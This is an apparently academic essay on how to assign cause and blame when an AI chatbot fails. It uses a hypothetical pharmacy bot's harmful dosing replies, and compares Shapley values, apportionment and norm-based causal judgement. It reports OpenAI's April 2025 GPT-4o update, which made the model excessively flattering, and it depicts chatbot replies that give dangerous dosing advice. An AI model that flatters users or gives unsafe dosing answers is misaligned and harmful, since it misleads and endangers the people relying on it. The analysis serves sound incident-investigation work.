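A quick repair can remove the symptom and leave the fault in place, as Anthropic's workaround for dropped tokens did in December 2024. If the pharmacy chain rewrites its prompt, most of its own dangerous replies will stop, but the new model version will still produce them for other deployers, including any that later write a similar prompt.

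Hitchcock and Knobe can reply with their distinction between correcting an abnormal condition and compensating for it. Suppose a journal's reviewer rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. The editor could choose another reviewer, or the author could write a paper that almost never uses "and". Either would save this paper, but only choosing another reviewer is a good general policy.

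In another of their examples, Lauren's job is to oil the machines in a factory and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown 3.34 on average, and the same statement about Jane 0.37. Jane could have prevented it too, but the factory relies on her doing other work, so sending her to oil the machines might cause new problems. The chain would be doing something similar if it kept "always answer" in its prompt and added a list of maximum doses.

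To use this reply, however, an investigator must know what counts as normal, which is hard with a model that is a few weeks old. An investigator can also expose a hidden fault by asking which change would prevent the same kind of failure elsewhere. The comparison across all deployers helps answer that question, and it points to the new version without any judgement about what is normal.

The chain and the developer can also make several repairs. Using an ordinary prompt and a working filter together leaves 2 harmful replies per 1,000, and going back to the previous version as well leaves none. An investigator who must name a single root cause would have to leave out some of these repairs. Listing them in the order they should be made would be better.

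### Answers that change with technology

Suppose a year after the harmful reply, the developer discovers how to remove the model's excessive obligingness in an hour, with no other effect on its behaviour. The weights would then be the best thing to change, even for this one chain. But the customer would still have received the same reply for the same reasons, and the numbers in the pharmacy table would be unchanged. It seems wrong that a later invention could change what caused an earlier event.

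Woodward notices a related tension in the optimal-intervention account. People who ask what caused an event usually reason backwards from it, but under this account they would look ahead to what would work on other occasions. The best defence of the account is to treat "the best thing to change" as advice based on the tools available at the time. We expect such advice to change, as doctors' treatments do, even though the causal facts behind it stay the same.

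This defence limits where the rule can be used. A safety team can choose a different repair whenever its tools improve, but a court deciding who should pay for last year's overdose can't let the answer depend on a tool that nobody had at the time.

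## The view that the harm should be divided among its causes

A court deciding who pays for an overdose can divide the harm among the conditions that produced it instead of naming a single cause. Lawyers call this apportionment. Investigators can do the same, and report what share of the failure was due to the new model version and what share to the prompt. This is consistent with Mill's point that every condition contributed. But it needs a rule for working out the shares, and different rules give very different shares from the same facts.

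### Why interacting causes are hard to divide

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much each contributed to a single event. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

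Lewontin criticized how people used claims that genes account for some percentage of a human trait. Geneticists get these percentages by measuring how much of the difference between people goes with differences in their genes, and how much with differences in their environments. Lewontin replied that this doesn't show how much genes contribute to causing the trait, and that the percentages depend on which genes and environments are common at the time. The pharmacy example has the same problem. Every deployer now uses the new version, so it accounts for none of the variation in harm between deployers, yet going back to the previous version would prevent about 98% of the harm.

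He wanted scientists to study what biologists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The pharmacy table is a norm of reaction for a chatbot. Anyone who divides the 60 harmful replies among their causes calculates the shares from that table, so the shares add no information about the chatbot.

Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add up. Suppose the new version always added the same number of harmful replies, whatever the prompt and the filter setting, and the same was true of the other two conditions. Then each condition's share would be the number it added, as with the two bricklayers, and there would be no need to argue about methods.

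The philosopher Elliott Sober traced the difficulty to the lack of a common unit. Without one, we can't call switching to another breed of plant a bigger or smaller change than switching to another fertiliser. Gravity and electricity are easier to compare, since both exert forces on a particle. A new set of weights and a new sentence in a prompt are more like the plant and the fertiliser. We can count the harmful replies that follow each change, but when the changes interact, the count depends on what else is in place.

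### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Epidemiologists have a standard model of interacting causes, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease and contains nothing redundant, much like Mackie's sets of conditions. Each member of the set is a component cause.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the consequences with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among 100,000 people, there is 1 case a year if they neither smoke nor drink, 3 if they only drink, 4 if they only smoke, and 12 if they do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, they would have had 3 cases, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they had not drunk, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 8, or 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because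 some of the cancers needed both causes, and the calculation counts those twice.

Both percentages are correct, because each gives the proportion of cases that removing one cause would prevent, but they are not parts of a whole. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and said that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, because one cancer can have several causes and the sum of the percentages has no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's idea to evolutionary biology, describes a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%.

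The developer in the pharmacy example could make the same mistake as those critics. Removing the chain's prompt would prevent 56 of the 60 harmful replies, or 93%, and going back to the model's previous version would also prevent 93%. If the developer considered only the prompt, it might conclude that its model can be to blame for at most 7%.

Rothman and Greenland also discuss a strain of fowl that develops yellow legs if fed yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and thinks the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, thinks the trait comes from diet. In Mackie's terms, the two farmers have different causal fields. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is "no reasonable way" to divide the causation between genes and diet.

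### Dividing the pharmacy's 60 harmful replies

The simplest way to try to divide the harm is Rothman and Greenland's method, which removes one condition at a time from the full set. The rate of harmful replies falls from 60 per 1,000 to 4 without the new version (W), to 4 without the chain's prompt (P), and to 20 with the filter back on, which removes D. Crediting each condition with the drop its removal causes gives 56 to W, 56 to P and 40 to D, a total of 152 for only 60 harmful replies.

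Another method starts with none of the conditions in place and adds each one alone. It assigns 2 of the 60 replies to W, 2 to P and none to D, which leaves 56 unassigned.

We can get shares that add up to exactly 60 by introducing the conditions one at a time and crediting each with the rise that follows. If the new version (W) comes first, it takes the rate from 0 to 2. The prompt (P) then takes it to 20 and the missing filter (D) takes it to 60, so the shares are 2, 18 and 40. In the order D, P, W, the missing filter gets 0, the prompt gets 4 and the new version gets 56. The missing filter therefore has the largest share in the first order and none in the second.

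The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each condition's contribution over every order in which the conditions can be introduced. Three conditions have six possible orders.

| Order of introduction | Credit to W | Credit to P | Credit to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, P, D | 2 | 18 | 40 |
| W, D, P | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| P, W, D | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| P, D, W | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| D, W, P | 4 | 56 | 0 |
| D, P, W | 56 | 4 | 0 |
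| **Average** | **23** | **23** | **14** |

With more conditions it is quicker to group the orders. If $v(S)$ is the rate with the set of conditions $S$ in place, and there are $n$ conditions in all, the share of condition $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every set that leaves out $i$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the new version, this gives

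$$\phi_W = \tfrac{1}{3}(2-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(20-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(60-4) = 23.$$

The same numbers can be calculated without using orders, which makes the method's assumptions easier to see. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, consider 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, of whom 35 get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, 4 got it from asbestos without needing smoking, 9 from smoking without needing asbestos, and 21 only because of both. The Shapley value assigns half of the 21 cases to each exposure.

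In the pharmacy, W alone produces 2 harmful replies and P alone produces 2. Together they produce 20, which is 16 more than the sum of their separate effects. Switching off the filter adds 2 with W alone and 2 with P alone. These amounts total 24, so the remaining 36 appear only with all three conditions. Shapley's method splits each extra amount equally among the conditions that must be present for it to occur. The new version gets its own 2, half of 16, half of 2 and a third of 36, which again makes 23. The missing filter gets half of 2, half of 2 and a third of 36, which makes 14.

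The table assigns only 4 of the 60 replies to a single condition. The other 56 needed more than one, as the wall needed both bricks and mortar, and the method splits them evenly by stipulation.

### What the equal split assumes

Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way for players to divide winnings when different teams could win different amounts. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the whole. Two players who would add the same amount to any team must get the same share. A player who never adds anything must get nothing. If the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined winnings must equal the sum of their shares in the separate games.

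The rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing suits causation well, since a condition that makes no difference in any combination is not a cause. The requirement that the shares add up to the whole is harder to justify. A court dividing a fixed sum of damages needs it, but all five parts of Rothman's lamp are necessary whether or not their percentages add up to 100. The rule that players who add the same amount get equal shares gives the new version and the prompt 23 each, but it ignores that 2% of deployers use such a prompt while all of them use the new version, and that the chain could have removed the prompt in minutes.

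Shapley's method does better than the but-for test when causes are redundant, such as two instructions that would each have produced the dangerous reply alone. The but-for test removes one cause at a time, so it assigns neither instruction any of the harm, while Shapley's average assigns half to each.

The shares also depend on how we count the players. The chain controlled both the prompt and the filter. If we treat these as a single condition, the new version alone produces 2 harmful replies, the chain's settings alone produce 4, and the two together produce 60. The extra 54 is split in half, so the developer's share is 29 and the chain's is 31. When we counted the prompt and the missing filter separately, the developer's share was 23 and the chain's was 37. Nothing about the chatbot is different. (How courts divide damages between companies is a separate matter, which depends on fault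 as well.)

Someone might also object that the conditions arrived in a particular order, so averaging in orders that never happened looks odd. If the chain had written its prompt and switched off its filter before the developer released the new version, the new version came last, and its share in the actual order is 56. The best reply is Mill's, that arriving last doesn't make a condition any more of a cause. If it did, the developer could have cut its share from 56 to 2 by releasing the version before the chain made its choices.

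History matters when the question is what changed. Dominik Janzing, Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley values for root-cause analysis in systems whose causal structure is known. One version of their method compares data from two periods and divides the change among the mechanisms that differ, so a mechanism that stayed the same gets no share. If we compare the pharmacy chatbot before and after the update, the new version gets the whole rise from 4 to 60, and the prompt and the missing filter get nothing. If the baseline is instead the absence of unusual conditions, the prompt and the missing filter get 23 and 14 respectively. Choosing the baseline is choosing what Mackie calls the causal field, and whoever uses the formula has to make that choice.

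There are also other averages besides Shapley's. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, start from the test that Wright and Puppe recommend to courts and favour a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure the power of voters. The basic index gives equal weight to every combination of the other conditions. For the pharmacy, it gives W 20, P 20 and D 11, which add up to 51. Scaled up to total 60, the shares are about 23.5, 23.5 and 13. The difference from Shapley's shares is small here, but no fact about the chatbot could determine which average is correct.

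### What happens to the random draw

All of these methods divide a rate that already averages over the random draws, so sampling gets no share of the 60. The shares describe 1,000 requests as a group and don't show what happened to any one customer.

To divide the harm to one customer, we would have to hold the draw fixed and ask which conditions that harmful reply depended on. If it depended on all three, each gets a third. If it depended on both the new version and the prompt, but the filter would have missed it anyway, the version and the prompt get half each and the missing filter gets nothing. Because of Shapley's requirement about combined games, these individual shares add up to 23, 23 and 14 over all 1,000 requests, whatever the mechanism behind the draw. The shares of the rate are therefore correct as averages, but the division for a particular harmed customer may be quite different,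 and most customers could not find out what it was.

We could instead treat the draw as a fourth condition and assume that without it the software would draw again. For a customer whose harmful reply needed this draw and all three other conditions, the new version and the prompt then get about 26% each, the missing filter 25% and the draw 23%. The share of each condition that people controlled falls from a third to about a quarter, and no one can collect damages for the draw's share. We could also add the customer's question and the server load as conditions, so a company that wanted a smaller share would have reason to argue for a longer list.

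For this reason, it seems better to leave out the draw when using the shares to decide who pays, and to say that the shares apply only to the rate.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Dividing the harm among its causes would be easier to justify if some conditions were more of a cause than others, because the shares could then reflect that difference. Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees.

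Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, holds that an event either is a cause or isn't, but that several causes can contribute to different extents. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, explain the distinction with Alice and Bob, who surround a tree together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, since neither did it alone, but Alice may have contributed more to the surrounding. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, builds a theory of compensation on this idea. The law usually holds a defendant either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. He argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

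Sara Bernstein wrote in 2017 that an adequate theory of degrees of causal contribution is "essential" for understanding how causation relates to moral responsibility. She also surveyed reasons to doubt that a metaphysical theory of causation could do this.

Carolina Sartorio argues that causation doesn't come in degrees. Her article *More of a Cause?* (2019) is about war, where some philosophers have tried to explain why civilians should be immune from attack by saying that they contribute too little to the fighting. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one case either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Each assassin contributes more in the second case if contribution means being close to necessary for the death, but more in the first if it means being close to sufficient. In *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, a summary on the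 blog Justice Everywhere, Sartorio says it makes no sense to ask whether a larger but unnecessary contribution is more of a cause than a smaller but necessary one. She compares the appearance of degrees to an optical illusion.

The missing filter in the pharmacy has a similar problem. It is fairly close to necessary, since restoring the filter would prevent two thirds of the harm, but it is far from sufficient, since it causes no harm without the other two conditions.

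Baron and colleagues agree with Sartorio that we should give up degrees of causation, and they offer replacements. In one of Sartorio's cases, three people each tip ten litres of poison into a lake. All of the first person's poison stays in the water, the second's evaporates, and only a drop of the third's remains. Anyone who wants to blame the first person more than the third can say that the first caused more pollution, without calling the first "more of a cause". A death can't be divided like this, but other things that come in degrees may help, such as how negligent each person was. If one director loses a company a million dollars through a common kind of carelessness, and another loses it a hundred thousand through outrageous recklessness, we can say how much each lost and how badly each behaved without saying which was more of a cause.

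Baron and colleagues use their own paper as another example. They imagine that one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asked who contributed most, they would want to know "most what?" Kaiserman accepts that there are several measures and that none is better than the others except for particular purposes. Baron and colleagues reply that there is then no reason to call any one of these measures the degree of causation.

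In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) use evidence about how people reason to defend the view that something can be more or less of a cause. When researchers told participants about more businesses dumping waste, the participants rated each business as less of a cause but were just as confident in their answers. Some were completely confident that something was a weak cause. This is evidence against the explanation that people give middling ratings merely because they are unsure whether something was a cause at all.

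Illari and colleagues also think scientists need degrees of causation because they usually have too many causes to handle. One well-known map of the influences on obesity contains 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Unlike a list of all 108, a rough ranking would help people decide what to do first, even if researchers disagree about how to measure contribution.

Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation for use in explanation and in choosing where to act, but they agree with their opponents that these degrees can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. The pharmacy numbers fit this distinction quite well. The new version and the prompt rank equally, ahead of the missing filter, whether we remove one condition at a time, add one at a time, or average over orders. A safety team with little time could use that ranking. But the missing filter's share of the total ranges from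 nothing to just over a quarter depending on the method, and a court would need a reason from outside the theory of causation to choose one.

### Sharing liability by testing repairs

Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, propose a rule for parties who can agree on a method before a failure. A car maker that buys sensors, software and brakes from different suppliers could write the rule into its contracts. After a failure, the maker compares each part with its specification, finds which parts caused the failure, and divides the cost.

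The method looks for the smallest sets of parts whose repair would have prevented the failure. To find one part's effect, it repairs the other parts in such a set and measures how far the system still is from safety. It averages this distance over all the sets that contain the part, then scales the results so that the shares add up to 1.

In one of their examples, an emergency braking system fails if the braking force reaches 250 units, and it reaches 420. Four parts are faulty. Repairing any one of them leaves the force at 380 or more, but repairing any two of three particular parts brings it down to 220 or less. Two of those three parts have errors of 10 and get 35% of the liability each. The third has an error of 8 and gets 30%. The fourth faulty part adds 10 units to the force but gets no liability, because no smallest set of repairs that prevents the failure includes it.

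Calculating Shapley values requires the outcome for every combination of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Aryan and colleagues save time by limiting how many parts a combination can include. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated systems of each size from 5 to 14 parts, and it usually gave the same shares as Shapley's formula. With combinations of up to three parts, the shares differed substantially in at most about 7% of the systems of any size.

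The result also depends on what rate of harmful replies the contract counts as a failure. In the pharmacy case, suppose the chain and the developer agree that 30 or more per 1,000 is a failure. Undoing any one of the three conditions brings the rate below 30, so each gets a third. Now suppose they set the limit at 5. Either going back to the previous version or using an ordinary prompt is enough, because each leaves a rate of 4. Restoring the filter leaves a rate of 20, which is still a failure, and no smallest set of repairs includes it. The new version and the prompt therefore get half each, and the missing filter gets nothing, even though the terms forbid switching it off.

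This is a drawback if the shares are supposed to measure how much each condition contributed. It matters less in a contract, because companies that agree on a limit in advance have also accepted its consequences. They might still want to check a few cases like this one before they sign.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several causes seem to have interacted in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI first attributed the problem, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explaining why it suspected a combination of training changes.

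The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably increased flattery further because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen the memory feature increase flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

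The main reward signal played a similar role to the pharmacy's filter, and weakening it mattered more once something else was pushing the model towards flattery. "The thumbs-up signal did it" is therefore a poor summary, though the failure might well not have happened without that signal.

OpenAI often tests small training adjustments separately before combining them into one model. This is like adding each condition alone to the baseline, which assigns 2, 2 and 0 to the pharmacy's conditions, and it can't detect harm that appears only in combination. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, but no pre-launch evaluation specifically measured flattery. The standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

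To calculate Shapley shares for the training changes, the company would have to train a model with every combination of them and measure how flattering each model was. The three changes it named would require 8 models, and ten changes would require 1,024. Until someone does this, a figure such as "40% due to user feedback" would be a guess. Even then, the company would have to decide whether to count the missing test and the decision to launch as causes. Running the test or deciding not to launch could have stopped the harm, but neither the missing test nor the launch decision would have made a model flatter anyone.

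OpenAI repaired the failure without knowing how much each cause had contributed. Late on the Sunday after the launch, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The system prompt was not among the changes OpenAI suspected, so dividing the blame among those changes would have assigned none to the prompt, which OpenAI altered first.

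## Which kind of norm decides what was abnormal

Someone who wants to name one cause instead of dividing the harm can name the abnormal condition. In the pharmacy example, that depends on what "abnormal" means. A statistical norm is what usually happens. By this norm the cause is the prompt, because only 2% of deployers use it, while 10% switch off the filter. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen under a rule, law, contract or moral standard. By this norm the cause is the missing filter, because switching it off breaks the developer's terms. A norm of proper function is how a device should work. By this norm the cause is the weights, because the new version falls short of the developer's published standard.

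In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe doubt that people keep these norms apart. They point out that when we call a person abnormal, we usually mean something between "rare" and "wrong". They suggest that people place each event on a single scale of normality because each kind of norm is a rough guide to the others. People often do what is best, and an option many people choose is unlikely to be terrible. If this is right, ordinary judgement will blend the three verdicts on the pharmacy, and experiments can show which norm influences it most.

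### Rules against frequencies

In Knobe and Fraser's 2008 pen experiment, people said that the rule-breaking professor caused the receptionist's problem and the assistant did not. Professors in the story took pens as readily as assistants did, so frequency can't explain the difference. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two follow-ups. In one, the department let both groups take pens, and people became less willing to say that the professor caused the problem. In the other, by Roxborough and Cumby, professors always took pens without permission, while assistants had permission but never took them, so the assistant's act was the rare one. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

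The pharmacy has the same conflict, because the prompt is rarer and the missing filter breaks a rule. If people treated it like the pens, they would name the filter. In Roxborough and Cumby's study, people's judgments followed the rule even though the frequencies were almost as far apart as possible, whereas the pharmacy's 2% and 10% are fairly close. But people may care more about a rule in an office they can picture than about a clause in terms of service they have never read.

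The strength of a rule also depends on who is judging. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2008 that people with opposing moral views on abortion made opposing causal judgements about the same acts. In the same way, two investigators could read the same pharmacy table and disagree about the cause, because one thinks a pharmacy without a filter is reckless and the other thinks the clause is boilerplate.

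To see whether norms of proper function have a similar effect, Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. On a scale from 1 to 7, people tended to agree that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit (4.9 on average) and to disagree that the black wire's did (2.7). The participants were the same 3,422 people who read about the doctor and the pharmacist, and the 327 philosophers among them showed the same pattern.

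Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful when several people maintain a machine. If every electrician follows the original design, nobody has to understand the whole machine or check what the others have done. Someone who moved the black wire instead would have to know whether the red wire could replace it. A developer's published standard can serve the same purpose. The pharmacy chain can't inspect the weights, so it has to write its prompts assuming the model will handle dosing questions as the developer promised.

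### A measure of causal strength

People imagining how an accident could have gone differently tend to undo whatever was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky told people about Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a truck ran a red light and hit him. Some read that he had left work early, and others read that he had left on time but taken a scenic route. When they completed his family's "if only" thoughts, the first group mostly had him leave at his regular time and the second mostly had him take his regular route.

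Icard and colleagues turned this tendency into a measure of how strongly people will call something a cause. They assume that people imagine a candidate cause $C$ as present or absent in proportion to how normal each possibility is. If they imagine $C$ absent, they ask whether the harm would have disappeared with everything else unchanged. Call the chance of this $N$, for necessity. If they imagine $C$ present, they ask whether the harm would still have followed had the other conditions varied as they usually do. Call the chance of this $S$, for sufficiency. Then

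$$\text{strength}(C) = [1-\Pr(C)] \times N + \Pr(C) \times S.$$

A conjunctive case is one in which the harm needs all the conditions at once. Removing $C$ always prevents the harm, so $N = 1$. With $C$ present, the harm follows only if the other conditions are present too, so $S = \Pr(O)$, where $O$ stands for all the others. This gives

$$\text{strength}(C) = 1 - \Pr(C) + \Pr(C)\Pr(O) = 1 - \Pr(C)\,[1 - \Pr(O)].$$

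Unless the other conditions are always present, the term in square brackets is positive, so the strength falls as $C$ becomes more common.

Suppose that the pharmacy's harm needs all three conditions, and that deployers choose their prompts and filter settings independently.

| Condition | How common it is | Chance that the other two are present | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain's prompt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.982 |
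| Missing filter | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.902 |
| New version | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In each row the first two numbers multiply to 0.002, the chance that all three conditions occur together. The scores therefore differ only because of how common each condition is. The new version scores almost nothing because every deployer has it. This agrees with Cheng and Novick (1991), cited by Woodward, who found that people don't judge a factor to be a cause if it is always present, as oxygen nearly always is.

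Harm can occur without all three conditions in the pharmacy table, and even with all three only 60 replies in 1,000 are harmful. Icard and colleagues tested only cases without chance, but their formula can be extended to cases with chance. An ordinary prompt would have spared at least 56 of the 60 harmed customers, and a working filter would have spared 40. If we use those proportions for $N$ and the average rates across deployers for $S$, the order stays the same: the prompt scores at least 0.91, the missing filter 0.60 and the new version 0.003.

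Icard and colleagues let $\Pr(C)$ stand for how readily people imagine $C$. They think this depends on both rules and frequencies, but they leave open how the two combine. Under their formula, the missing filter would count as more of a cause than the prompt only if the ban made people treat a missing filter as though fewer than 2% of deployers lacked one, when the true figure is 10%.

### When the abnormal condition counts for less

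Other cases are disjunctive, meaning that any one of the conditions would have been enough. If both of two such causes occurred, removing one would not have prevented the outcome, so $N = 0$. Either one guarantees it, so $S = 1$, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{strength}(C) = \Pr(C).$$

Here the more normal condition gets the higher score. According to Icard and colleagues, nobody had predicted this before, so they tested it. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. In some versions one person is enough to set it off, and in others it takes two. Billy is either allowed in the room or has been told to stay away. They recruited 480 people for four stories about broken rules and another 480 for four stories about unlikely events, such as throws of dice. After they dropped people who failed questions about the story, 426 answers remained in the first group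 and 370 in the second. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the candidate caused the outcome.

| Candidate cause | Outcome needed both causes | Either cause was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Kept the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Was unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Was likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

So "name the abnormal condition" describes ordinary judgement only when the conditions work together. Suppose the chain's prompt had contained two instructions, one used by 2% of deployers and the other by 30%, and either alone would have produced the dangerous reply. People should then be more willing to name the common instruction. Investigators who want to follow ordinary judgement therefore have to establish how the conditions combine before they ask which was unusual.

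Woodward describes an experiment by Quillien and Lucas (2023) in which a player wins by drawing coloured balls from at least two of three urns. The first urn has one coloured ball in 20, the second has 10 and the third has 19. When the player drew a coloured ball from all three, people gave most credit to the second urn, even though a coloured ball was much less likely from the first. Woodward explains that the player was most likely to win with the second and third urns, and of those two, the second was less likely to yield a coloured ball. When the player drew a black ball from the third urn, winning required coloured balls from both of the others, and people gave most credit to the first.

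One party's breach can also change how much of a cause people judge another party to be. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) found that when the detector needed two people, participants judged Suzy less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there, although she did the same thing in both versions. When one person was enough to set off the detector, Billy's breach made no difference to Suzy's rating. The pharmacy's developer could benefit from this effect. If the chain broke the terms by switching off the filter, people may judge the new version less of a cause than if the terms had allowed it, even though the version adds just as many harmful replies either way.

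Switching off a filter can be a case of what philosophers call *double prevention*, which means stopping something that would have stopped the harm. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* opens with Mike, who knocks over a bottle, and Peter, who prevents Jack from catching it. Most people would say that Mike caused the spill more than Peter did, although the spill depended on both. Whoever switches off a filter is in Peter's position, and the new version and the prompt are in Mike's. This might also make people slow to name the filter first, despite the breach of terms.

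### Whether "cause" means "responsible"

Hitchcock and Knobe think norms affect causal judgements directly, by steering people towards some alternatives and away from others. Samland and Waldmann (2016) proposed that "cause" can mean either that something contributed to an outcome or that someone is morally responsible for it. When a person in a story breaks a rule, readers are more likely to take the word in the second sense. On this view, the rule changes how readers interpret the question without changing their beliefs about what contributed to the outcome.

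Their evidence came from a story about a garden whose owner wants his two gardeners to use only one brand of fertiliser, because mixing brands could damage the plants. Alex uses the approved brand, Benni uses another, and the plants they both tend dry up. People singled out Benni over Alex, but when asked about the two chemicals, they did not single out Benni's in the same way. The rule applies to the gardeners and not to the fertiliser, so Samland and Waldmann concluded that people were judging Benni's responsibility.

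In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) repeated the study with 610 people, 439 of whom passed the comprehension checks, and got the same pattern. They also asked which alternatives were worth considering. People thought it relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently, but much less so for the chemical. These answers correlated with their causal judgements, so a theory based on alternatives can explain the garden case as well as the ambiguity theory can.

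To separate the two theories, Phillips and Kominsky needed a norm that applies to an object, so they described a vending machine that gives out pencils and erasers in a university department. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and a student who later needs a pencil for a test finds none left. In one version, the rules forbid professors to take pencils. In the second, the red lever is supposed to give only an eraser but regularly drops a broken pencil as well, and Professor Smith, who wants an eraser, doesn't know this. In the third, nobody breaks a rule and both levers work.

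Of the 403 people recruited, 258 answered the check questions correctly. When the professor broke the rule, people preferred to name the professor over the assistant, but had no similar preference for the red lever over the black one. When the red lever was faulty, they preferred to name it, and had no similar preference for the professor. The fault was regular and people rated it as likely, so they were not just picking out a rare event. They could hardly have meant that the lever was morally responsible.

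The disjunctive results also count against the ambiguity theory. If people rated rule-breakers highly because they held them responsible, Billy's rating should not have fallen when he broke the rule in the case where one person was enough to set off the detector. Icard and colleagues allow that moral judgement may also have a separate effect. In the conjunctive story with a good outcome, where a car starts, the rule-breaker's advantage was smaller than in the others, perhaps because people are reluctant to give wrongdoers credit. *The good, the bad, and the timely* makes a similar distinction about the pens, where the professor's act was wrong both because it broke a rule and because it led to a bad result.

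Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood defend a stronger version of the responsibility view, on which ordinary causal statements are close to statements about responsibility. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested three theories of causation against people's answers to variations on a simple story. None of the theories fitted, though they could make the two that take normality into account fit by drawing on the responsibility view. Sytsma (2021), in *Crossed Wires*, questions the vending machine argument's assumption that people apply words such as "responsible" and "blame" only to certain agents. If people are willing to blame a wire or a lever in some ordinary sense, a faulty lever can't show that "cause" means something other than "responsible".

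The faulty lever and the disjunctive results seem to make it unlikely that *moral* responsibility explains everything. Sytsma's broader sense of "responsibility" is harder to rule out, and it may be close to Hitchcock and Knobe's idea of a thing that departed from how it should have been. On both accounts, someone who publishes a finding about a chatbot faces a similar risk. Many readers of "the missing filter caused the overdose" will conclude that the chain did wrong, whether the word "cause" means that or merely suggests it. "A working filter would have stopped 40 of the 60 harmful replies" doesn't carry the same suggestion.

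### Rarity and knowledge

The evidence suggests that rarity matters in its own right, not only because people mistake what is unusual for what is forbidden. Icard and colleagues found an effect of rarity in stories where nobody broke a rule, though it was smaller (a difference of 1.0 point in conjunctive cases, against 2.24 for broken rules). Gerstenberg and Icard's animations of moving balls, which Woodward discusses, involved no people. When a ball could pass a gate only because two others had both got through, viewers overwhelmingly named the one that was usually blocked as the cause. When either would have been enough, they named the one that usually got through.

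With people, however, rarity and knowledge often go together. Suppose an outcome needs two people to act, one of whom acts every day and the other almost never. The person who rarely acts can foresee the outcome, because the other is almost certain to act too, while the person who acts daily has no reason to expect it. Someone who names the rare actor as the cause may be responding to this foresight. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado ran two experiments on statistical norms, and the first tested Icard and colleagues' measure against a rival theory. They also controlled for what agents know, which they call an often neglected factor.

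The garden study varied Benni's knowledge directly. In different versions of the story, he chose the wrong fertiliser, picked it up by accident, had never heard about Tom's decision, or used it because Alex had lied to get him into trouble. How strongly people singled him out depended on which version they read.

Similarly, people would probably see a pharmacy chain as more of a cause if its managers chose to run without a filter than if a technician left it off by mistake, and as even less of one if the developer had never mentioned that a filter was required. The filter would have stopped the same 40 replies in all three cases. What the chain knew affects how much blame it deserves, and an investigator can report that separately without changing the estimate of what the missing filter did.

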